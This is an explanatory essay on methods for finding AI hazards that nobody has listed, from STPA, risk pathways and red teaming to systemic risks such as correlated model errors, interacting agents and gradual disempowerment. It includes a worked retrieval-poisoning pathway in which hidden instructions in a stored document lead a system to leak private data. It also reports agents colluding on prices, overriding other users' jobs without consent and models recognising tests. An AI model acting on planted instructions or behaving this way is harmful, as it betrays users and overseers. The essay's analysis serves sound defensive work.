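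STPA is meant to find hazards that nobody has listed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) traces it to the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. Fault trees and FMEA, by contrast, are used to look for broken components. In STPA, the analyst first names the losses to prevent and then the hazardous states that could lead to them. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long, and turns the answers into rules that the system must obey.

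Doshi and colleagues adapt the procedure for AI agents. They list everyone the calendar agent affects, write down what each person values and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. They then identify behaviours that could cause the leak and write a requirement to prevent them, which is enforced by software outside the agent. The simplest requirement stops private event details from reaching the email tool. In a formal model of the system, an automated checker quickly found leaks without such requirements. With them, it found none in sequences of steps up to a fixed length.

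That is a strong result for the model, but it depends on someone having thought of privacy. Doshi and colleagues also limit their method to single-task agents, because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements hard to write. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) points to a related weakness in traditional hazard analysis, where analysts exclude some risks by fixing the system's boundary in advance.

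*From Silos to Systems* (2024) extends STPA to cover accidents in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. Analysts using traditional STPA do not usually consider these accidents, because they assume that a system's capabilities are fixed. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) recommends conventional techniques where a linear chain of causes leads to harm, and STPA where feedback loops or cascading failures are likely.

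Language models can now carry out much of this analysis, which saves labour but adds hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and finds, for example, that a tampered description of a system could steer the analysis, and that the tool could email a report while errors remain unresolved.

### Starting from a system's aspects

A general-purpose model has no single function and few separable parts, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the system's characteristics, which it calls aspects. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is its knowledge of fields such as biochemistry. Affordances are the connections and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. A fourth category, impact domains, covers the areas where harm would occur, such as people's privacy or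 public infrastructure.

Each category branches into narrower groups over five levels, ending in individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for complete coverage only at the upper levels. The hazards at the bottom are examples, and assessors have to add their own, partly by borrowing from older fields. An assessor could start with phishing, a standard entry in catalogues of cyberattacks, and add the hazard that an attacker uses an AI system's knowledge of psychology to write more convincing messages.

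Assessors then run a bottleneck analysis, in which they raise one aspect to its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed and ask what new harm becomes possible. For the paper-buying agent, they might imagine that it has the same skills but can pay from any company account. They also separate harms of competence from harms of incompetence. A harm of competence occurs when the system succeeds at something nobody wanted, such as winning a discount by lying to the supplier. A harm of incompetence occurs when it fails at something people did want, as when it misreads the quantity to order. Standard tests are better at detecting incompetence, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms.

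Finally, assessors look at pairs of aspects for dangers that neither has alone. The number of combinations rises quickly. With 50 aspects there are

50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs

and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend that assessors cover larger groups by working from known and imagined threats instead of going through every combination. This brings back some of the dependence on imagination that the method was supposed to reduce.

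The analysis produces risk pathways. One of their examples concerns an AI system that looks up stored documents before it answers questions:

1. The system can add outside documents to its store without supervision.
2. An attacker can therefore supply a document that contains hidden instructions.
3. The system processes the document and stores it.
4. During a routine query, the system retrieves the document and follows the instructions.
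5. It forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it.
6. The people whose data it was lose their privacy.

Assessors can build such a chain forwards from a capability or backwards from a harm, then check the two versions against each other for gaps. The chain also shows where the attack could be stopped. Screening new documents would stop it at step 3. Limiting where the system can send data would stop it at step 5, along with other attacks that end the same way, including some that nobody has traced.

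The main advantage of the method proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues is breadth. Developers usually focus on a system's capabilities, but this method has assessors also examine its affordances and the setting in which people use it. It analyzes each pathway in less depth in order to cover more of them. Wisakanto and colleagues expect it to reveal risks that current tests overlook and others that follow from known trends. For risks that nobody is aware of or understands, they recommend continuing to explore and including a generous margin in the risk estimate.

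### Open-ended red teaming

In red teaming, testers deliberately attack or misuse a system to learn how it fails. Many red teams work from a list and score the system on each item, for example by trying to get a model to explain how to make each of 20 dangerous substances. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) reserves the term "open-ended" for red teaming that does not restrict testers to predefined categories of risk. This kind of testing is meant to find hazards that are missing from such lists.

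One example is the growing amount of text that a model can read at once. A developer might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only if it learned the relevant facts in training, and so remove those facts from the training data. A tester then includes scientific papers in a request, and the model can help after reading them. A test of what the model already knows would have missed this. The developer now has to revise the risk pathway and reconsider any safeguard that relied on the old one.

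Campos and colleagues say the testers need relevant expertise, a systematic way of exploring, and enough time and access to the model. Some should come from outside the company, and the developer should promise not to interfere with their findings or suppress them. The findings then go through several stages of triage to work out which could lead to harm, perhaps starting with a fishbone diagram of possible causes. The most serious get a full risk model.

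A red team that finds nothing has not shown that there is nothing to find. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often unclear how to search for failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen test conversations all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If users hold a million conversations a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 100 times daily. Skilled testers do better than random sampling when they have some idea where to look, but they have no such idea when nobody has imagined the hazard. Wisakanto and colleagues write that testers also struggle with models that can recognise a test and adapt to it. Testers who study one model in isolation will also miss hazards that appear only after many people or firms have adopted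 it.

### Automated search for unexpected behaviour

Automated tools can try far more cases than human testers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) argues that companies usually discover the full range of a model's failures only after release, as users run into them, and introduces a tool called SURF in response. An operator describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a user without good reason, in ordinary language. SURF then tries prompts with different combinations of attributes and concentrates on the combinations that reliably produce the failure. It needs no access to the model's internal workings. Tests with SURF found that unintended behaviour was widespread in frontier models. But the operator has to name the type of failure first, so SURF only discovers where and how that failure occurs.

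Other tools look for patterns among failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a method that searches a tree of possible questions, returning to the promising branches, and then groups individual errors into recurring failure modes. It found a substantially broader range of failures than fixed benchmarks did. *CART* (2026) compares replaying fixed test cases with a search that starts from the same cases and adapts to the model's responses. The adaptive search exposed weaknesses that replay had undersampled, and these differed from model to model. It spent most of its tests on poorly judged confidence and on false statements that lead to further false statements, because those kept yielding new variants. It ran fewer tests of whether the model would reveal its identity, but these had the highest failure rate. Ranking dangers by the number of tests would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

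*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) came closest to testing whether an automated search can find a new kind of failure. Earlier experiments had covered six named families of rewording that cause a language model to give wrong answers. For the new search, the researchers took 241 exam questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly and had a generator rewrite them naturally, without telling it to follow the six families. The search started with four candidate rewrites per question and ran for three rounds. A scoring formula, fixed in advance, used signals from inside the Qwen model to predict which rewrites would cause errors, and nobody looked at the model's answers until the search was over. The formula picked out a group of rewrites with more failures than usual, but the search did not lead to a new family of rewording that would work across questions.

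One negative result on one model is not enough to establish what automation can do, and wrong answers to exam questions are very different from catastrophic hazards. But the result fits the pattern of the other tools, which are better at finding more examples of a known type of failure than at finding a new type. This is partly because an automated search needs a rule for what counts as failure. A tool that checks whether the buying agent chose the cheapest paper would pass an agent that got its price by deceiving the supplier.

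### What two teams' overlap can reveal

No method finds every hazard, so assessors want to estimate how many they have missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that researchers have long used this capture-recapture method to estimate how many defects remain in software after inspection, treating each inspector's findings as a catch.

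Two teams that look for hazards separately could do the same. If one finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂ and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, which leaves about 18 that both missed. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small numbers, gives an estimated total of (31 × 25 ÷ 13) − 1, or about 59.

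The calculation assumes that a hazard's presence on one list makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This does not hold if the teams share assumptions. For example, a system might have 100 hazards, of which 40 are in a catalogue that both teams have read and 60 are of a kind that neither team would think to look for. If each team finds 20 of the 40, with 10 in common, the estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. The teams would conclude that they had missed 10 hazards when they had missed 70, and they could not detect the mistake from their figures. Two teams that use the same language model as their analyst could easily make this mistake.

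The estimate will instead be too high if the teams divide the work between them, because their lists will barely overlap. It may also be too high if the teams describe the same hazard differently and fail to recognise the match.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested whether capture-recapture could estimate how many actions AI agents had taken when every log of those actions was incomplete. A separate ledger, hidden from the estimator, held the true count. Theodoro repeatedly shut down and restarted the components that carried two of the logs, so both lost records. A third source recorded the final state of the system, such as which files had changed. With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs because of problems with their data, and counting those as failures lowers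 the success rate to 90%.

Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the same 277 runs. The two logs tended to lose records at the same time, so their agreement gave little information about what both had lost. When Theodoro also simulated logs that lost actions with no trace in the final state at a rate a fifth higher than other actions, the success rate fell to 19%, while the intervals grew barely wider. When the estimator had no exact identifier and had to match records by what an action did, the success rate in one of two settings was 40% instead of 95%.

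Hazards have no identifiers and no hidden ledger, so estimates of how many remain deserve less trust than these estimates. The most useful lesson is to choose a second team that works differently from the first. Such a team is more like the record of the final state, whereas one with the same training, catalogue and tools resembles the second log. For the paper-buying agent, a company could give the guideword analysis to its engineers and ask fraud investigators to attack the agent without seeing the engineers' table. The company has good reason to keep looking if most of the hazards the investigators list are new. If the two lists are mostly the same, few unlisted hazards may remain, or both groups may have overlooked the same ones.

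## Hazards that arise as AI spreads through the economy

Most safety tests examine one AI system at a time. Suppose a company's paper-buying agent passes all of them, and 5,000 other offices then install the same agent. A trade website wrongly reports that a large paper mill has closed. Each agent reads the report, predicts a shortage and orders three months' supply, which is within its spending limit and may be sensible for a single office. Together the orders empty the warehouses. Prices rise, the agents treat the higher prices as further evidence of a shortage, and they order again. Repeating the tests would not reveal a fault, because every agent worked as designed.

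A test of one model does not measure how many other organisations use it, how other agents respond to it, or which skills people stop practising once they have it. For example, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, warned that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent operates according to its objectives (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

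Systemic risks are risks that result from wide use of AI across society and the economy, though the EU's AI Act gives the term a different legal meaning. They can arise when AI systems fail in correlated ways, when agents interact, when people depend on AI, and when humans gradually lose influence.

### Correlated failure

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If every firm's failure has a separate cause, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If all 100 firms instead use the same model, and the only danger is a fault in that model with a 1% chance of appearing, the expected number is still 0.01 × 100 = 1, but the failures all happen at once.

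| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 10 firms fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 firms fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

An economy can usually cope when one firm in 100 fails each year, because customers move to the other 99. It may have no way to cope if all 100 fail on the same day, as they could if they relied on the same AI model. If that model has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of seeing no failures over ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so a regulator who relied on past events would probably conclude that the shared model was safer than separate ones.

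Each firm faces a 1% risk in both cases and can't tell from its own records which case it is in. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) makes this point about financial firms, which cannot see a shared dependency from their own position or remove it with their own controls. Using several suppliers reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it. If half of each firm's risk comes from its own faults and half from a fault common to all the models, all 100 firms still have a 0.5% chance of failing together.

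#### How often different models make the same mistakes

Buying from a different AI supplier protects a firm against an outage at the most popular one, but it protects less against wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. This suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

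Shared errors weaken the common practice of asking several models and taking the majority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted.

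Statisticians can express this loss as an effective number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

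Many companies use one model to check another, so it matters how often both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

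If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 4.2%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 3.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations for pairs of models within the same family and across families, respectively, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. The models in their data had error rates above 10%, and choosing the second model from another family reduced joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company choosing a model as a checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

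Estimates based on pairwise correlations can understate the chance that all models fail together, even when the correlation for every pair is known. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, but the 95% interval for the true rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above the prediction.

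These experiments measured only answers to test questions, so they cannot be used to estimate the 1% in the example of the 100 firms. A shared mistake causes simultaneous failures only if many firms act on it before anyone notices. But the experiments show that an assessor should not treat two models' errors as independent just because the models come from different companies.

#### Is uniformity always bad?

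Researchers often call heavy reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the analogy is drawn too hastily. They doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere, and they think its effects on people's agency could be good or bad.

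In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Random ranking is a poor standard for judging this result, because twenty perfect recruiters filling the same job would all choose the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%. Agreement does harm when the shared judgement is wrong, so an assessor has to examine the errors separately from the agreement.

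### Interaction between agents

Agents can also cause harm by responding to one another. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates a feedback loop among AI agents that advise ordinary investors and run on a few shared models:

1. Prices fall, and the agents' risk checks tell many clients to sell.
2. The clients' sales reach the market at about the same time.
3. There are too few buyers to absorb the sales, so prices fall further.
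4. The lower prices enter the next round of risk checks, and the agents recommend more sales.

Whether AI traders calm a market or disrupt it may depend on the quality of the information they share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which a share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. But when all the traders were AI and each received commentary every round claiming that the official estimate of value was 25–30% too high, the average gap between price and true value reached five to seven times the baseline. In a separate test of seven models, pairs with higher general ability also behaved more alike in ways that a share's mispricing did not explain. The market had one asset and each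 run used copies of one model, so real markets could behave differently, but the experiment shows that AI traders can go from calming a market to disrupting it without any change to the models.

AI agents can also end up worse off when they try to predict what others will do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a choice of two roads. When one added sentence warned that others might follow a routing tip, most of the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way but did not settle on one road. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided,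 and their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

Interacting AI systems can also collude without an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without exchanging messages, they learned to charge more than competing firms normally would and to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices for a while. Testing one program alone could not reveal this, because the high price depends on how the rival responds.

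In a cascade, one failure sets off others. An agent that misreads an invoice may pass a wrong total to a second company's accounting agent, which then blocks a genuine payment. If each failure causes R further failures on average, and R is below 1, a single failure eventually leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − R)

failures, including itself. The total is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9, so a modest increase in the number of connections between firms can greatly enlarge the damage. If R is 1 or more, failures may go on spreading until there are no more connected systems to reach or someone cuts the connections.

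#### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. They compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

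No software could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445,

while a budget of $1,000 per patient paid for treating only 14. The experiment therefore measured how much safety each arrangement gave up to save money.

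On the sepsis task, the teams' software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points with a model called Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and only 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from testing the same model as a single agent, or from the team's results on the other task.

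Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and found that agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover harm to patients and to try to fix the harm they did discover. Averaged across the five models, the advantage of single agents shrank from 24 points to 4 once the analysis controlled for those three behaviours. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

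Neither asking agents to review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. All the models came from one company and the tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to ordinary work.

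The agents in that experiment had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a limited resource. It compared a team of agents, one for each person, with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings.

| Setting | What the users share | Coordinator | Team whose agents can communicate |
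|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | A budget too small for all their jobs | 64% of the best possible value | 30% |
| Software release | Testing machines with too little time before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | A full appointment calendar | 85% success | 70% |
| Personal assistants | A group order or booking | Met one user's special request about twice as often as the team | About half as often as the coordinator |

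The percentages in the table are for Claude Opus 5. The other models also did worse in teams in these settings, though the causes differed. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to 16 users, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models' agents often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent. In the group orders, other agents sent the special request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47–67% of completed runs.

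Small changes to the rules sometimes closed the gap. When the ordering system made agents read their messages before paying, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. Clearer booking instructions raised the success of Opus 5's clinic teams from 71% to 95% across all the clinic scenarios, well above the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents therefore need not do worse, but someone must be able to set the rules. A clinic can do that for its own booking system, but nobody has that authority over all the agents that use the open internet. Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared workspaces may lack both a team lead and common guidance.

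#### Scenarios for systems that do not exist yet

Researchers can look for dangerous interactions between AI agents before anyone builds them. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) do this with detailed scenarios in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They choose a field, use recent technical developments to imagine how agents might operate in it, and diagram the agents and their connections. They then look for emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that nobody could deduce from its separate parts. They name each harmful pattern as a risk and describe it in abstract terms so that assessors in other fields can check for it.

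In one scenario, AI agents trade energy on a smart electricity grid. Four patterns emerge: agents herd, collude without an agreement, make the market chaotic when different kinds of agents interact, and develop their own ways of communicating. The other scenario, about social welfare, ends in implicit social scoring. The method can be used without a working system, but it gives no probabilities and, like other structured analysis, depends on what analysts can imagine.

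### Dependence

People who hand a task to an AI system may lose the ability to do it without one. Managers reassign staff, new recruits never learn the old method, and the organisation stops maintaining its forms, phone lines and older software. An outage of the same length then does more damage each year, even if the AI system has not changed.

Suppose an insurance company receives 1,000 claims a day. In the first year after it adopts AI, its staff can still handle 800 a day by hand, so a five-day outage leaves a backlog of 5 × 200 = 1,000 claims. Five years later the remaining staff can handle only 200 a day, and the same outage leaves 4,000. Over the same period, the supplier has reduced outages from two a year to one every two years, so the average backlog created per year is still 2,000 claims. Each outage now leaves four times the backlog, and staff get less practice because outages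 are rarer. A manager who watched only the yearly average would see no change, and one who counted outages would see an improvement.

There is some direct evidence that skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also covered one visual skill over a few months, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to accountants or air traffic controllers over ten years.

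Organisations may overestimate how well they would manage without AI. KPMG (2026), a consultancy that advises banks, reports that over 90% of bank executives believe their organisations would cope with a major disruption to AI. Around half have tested this with only one scenario, and more than a quarter have not tested it at all. The figures measure preparation and confidence, not how much capacity the banks have lost.

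AI developers face a version of this problem in their own safety work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors, says that developers now use AI across their organisations, including to evaluate and oversee other AI systems. Delegating oversight this way could erode a developer's understanding of its own risk management. If the overseeing model then proved unreliable, the developer might have too few people able to take over.

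Dependence makes correlated failure worse. A hospital that loses its AI system can normally send patients to another hospital, but if both use the same model, the same outage removes that help just when staff are least able to work without the system.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control over their future without any sudden event and without any AI system seizing power. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

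1. Economies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI systems become able to do more of this work at lower cost, and competition pushes organisations to use them.
3. Institutions that need people less have weaker reasons to respond to what people want.
4. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. For example, companies that employ few people could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

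The third step might work through taxes, for example. A government that raises most of its money from wages has a strong interest in a healthy, educated and cooperative workforce. If most of its revenue came from a few automated companies, it could neglect schools and lose little income, as some oil-rich governments have been able to. Citizens would still vote, but they could no longer back up their demands by threatening to strike or emigrate.

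The most direct objection is that people would keep their votes, their property and their legal rights. They could tax automated companies and share the proceeds, and many societies already protect children and retired people who do no paid work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that these protections are less secure than they look, because they depend on the power of working-age adults who care about those groups. The disagreement is about whether legal rights can survive for long without economic bargaining power. The historical evidence is only partial, because no society has yet been able to do without most of its workers.

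A more optimistic reply is that loyal AI assistants would warn people about the danger and help them resist it. This may work for threats that one person can avoid, but it is less likely to work where competition causes the problem, because each company's assistant could correctly advise the company to automate before its rivals do. Agents that each serve one user faithfully can still produce a poor result for the group, as the experiments with shared computing budgets showed on a very small scale.

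Others doubt the premises, because customers may go on preferring human teachers, carers and performers, and organisations may adopt AI slowly enough for laws to adjust. The argument is also hard to test, since it does not specify a date or level of automation at which people would lose influence. The pathway it describes is plausible, but the evidence so far does not show how likely societies are to follow it to the end. Casper and colleagues treat the possibility as a reason to design new institutions for AI agents, such as systems for contracts, mediation and reputation. They add that it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

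### Looking for hazards across the whole economy

Because tests of single models miss these hazards, regulators and researchers are developing methods that examine many organisations or agents together.

| Method | Mechanisms it can detect | How early |
|---|---|---|
| Stress scenarios | Correlated failure and dependence; some interactions, if many firms take part | Before the event, once someone has thought of the scenario |
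| Multi-agent simulation | Interaction, and correlated behaviour among agents | Before wide use, if the simulated agents resemble the real ones |
| Adoption data | The build-up of shared suppliers and dependence; some signs of lost human influence | During adoption, months or years before a failure |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Interaction between deployed agents; shared suppliers; developers' dependence on AI oversight | Before a failure for shared suppliers; usually once trouble has begun for interactions |

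#### Stress scenarios

In a stress test, a regulator describes a severe but plausible event and asks firms to work out what it would do to them. The Bank of England has moved towards testing AI this way in 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it was using scenario analysis and simulations, including tests for herding.

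The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through shared technologies and providers. The Bank's 2027 test of operational resilience will include a scenario based on frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). An industry group rehearsed the loss of a global cloud computing provider in October, and financial authorities scheduled a December exercise to practice coordinating their responses to several simultaneous AI incidents.

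A test that covers the whole system can reveal problems that separate tests miss. Suppose that ten banks each plan to switch to the same backup supplier if their main AI provider fails, and the supplier has room for three. Each plan looks sound when a regulator examines it alone, but if all ten banks tried to switch on the same day, seven would have no backup. The Bank of England already has a suitable exercise, called a system-wide exploratory scenario. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that AI was one option for the next such exercise, but that the Bank had made no decision.

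Stress tests suit correlated failure best because an outage is easy to specify. A regulator can also use them to measure dependence, provided that firms switch the AI system off for a day and work without it. A written answer would only show how confident the executives are. The tests are of little use for a gradual loss of influence, which has no single event to simulate.

#### Simulation

Simulations let researchers discover interactions they did not write into a scenario. The Bank of England and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, are running one called Project Logos. Business Quarter reports that the project places AI agents in simulated financial markets as portfolio managers. Researchers can change the number of agents, the models they run on or the news they receive, and repeat the same crisis under each condition, which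 nobody could do in a real market.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) warns that its numbers are illustrative and fit no real market. It calls them "existence proofs of structure" and says the unsolved problem is estimating the values from data on real deployments. A simulation can therefore show that a feedback loop is possible well before it happens, but the probability remains almost unknown.

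The amount of computation required is another limit. Paliskara and colleagues turned 74 of their scenarios into a public benchmark. Running each one once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A regulator would need many runs to find rare failures and would have to repeat them whenever developers released new models. Most of these scenarios also involve no more than a few dozen agents, far fewer than a national payment system might one day contain.

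#### Adoption data

Surveys of who uses AI, and for what, can show rising exposure long before any harm occurs. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published one in October 2026. Among the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set limits, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. If use of agents with conditional or broad autonomy rose quickly, regulators would have reason to look harder for interactions between firms' agents.

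A survey needs the right questions. Suppose that every firm in a sector uses AI, and that three models have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market. The chance that two randomly chosen firms rely on the same model is

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

If ten models had equal shares, the chance would be 0.10. A survey measuring only whether firms used AI would show 100% in both cases. Regulators also need to know which model each product uses, since firms often buy software without learning whose model it contains. To track dependence, regulators could ask firms how long they could keep working without AI and when they last tried.

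Adoption data is also the most promising source of early evidence about whether people are losing influence. A government could track the share of its revenue that comes from taxes on wages, or the share of official decisions that a person has the time and authority to overturn. A fall in either figure would not prove that people were losing influence, because it could have other causes. An ageing population, for example, also reduces revenue from wages. But a steady fall in several such measures would be a warning that no stress test could provide.

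#### Ecosystem monitoring

Surveys rely on what firms know about themselves and choose to report. Casper and colleagues propose to add ecosystem monitoring, which means tracking AI systems, their users and their effects across the economy. They recommend research on several sources of information:

- Cloud providers could help to show who is running large numbers of agents.
- Agents could carry digital identities, so that investigators can trace an action to the responsible person or company.
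- Developers could share data on how people use their models, with protections for privacy.
- Tools that trace a model's ancestry could show that products with different names share the same base model.
- Developers could measure how much of their own research and safety oversight they have handed to AI.

The ancestry tools could expose a shared dependency before it causes a failure, while agent identities are more useful once something has started to go wrong. In the paper-buying example, a supplier that could identify its customers' agents would quickly learn that thousands of orders came from the same product, and could ask the product's developer to pause them. Without identities, the supplier would see only a surge in demand from apparently unrelated offices.

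Monitoring works best when the people being watched have no reason to hide. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that hostile users can get around most of the methods, and that some popular agents already ignore website owners' instructions to automated visitors. Outsiders also know little about the systems that developers use internally. Even with complete records, warnings would be hard to identify, since a burst of similar orders could be the start of a cascade or an ordinary back-to-school rush. To tell the two apart, regulators would need a record of normal agent behaviour, collected before any problems begin.

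## What company frameworks and laws require for unlisted hazards

If monitoring reveals an unlisted hazard, someone has to be responsible for acting on it. For frontier AI, most of that responsibility lies with the developers, through their own safety frameworks and the laws that refer to those frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. The frameworks and the laws therefore list similar hazards, usually weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and contain much less about other hazards.

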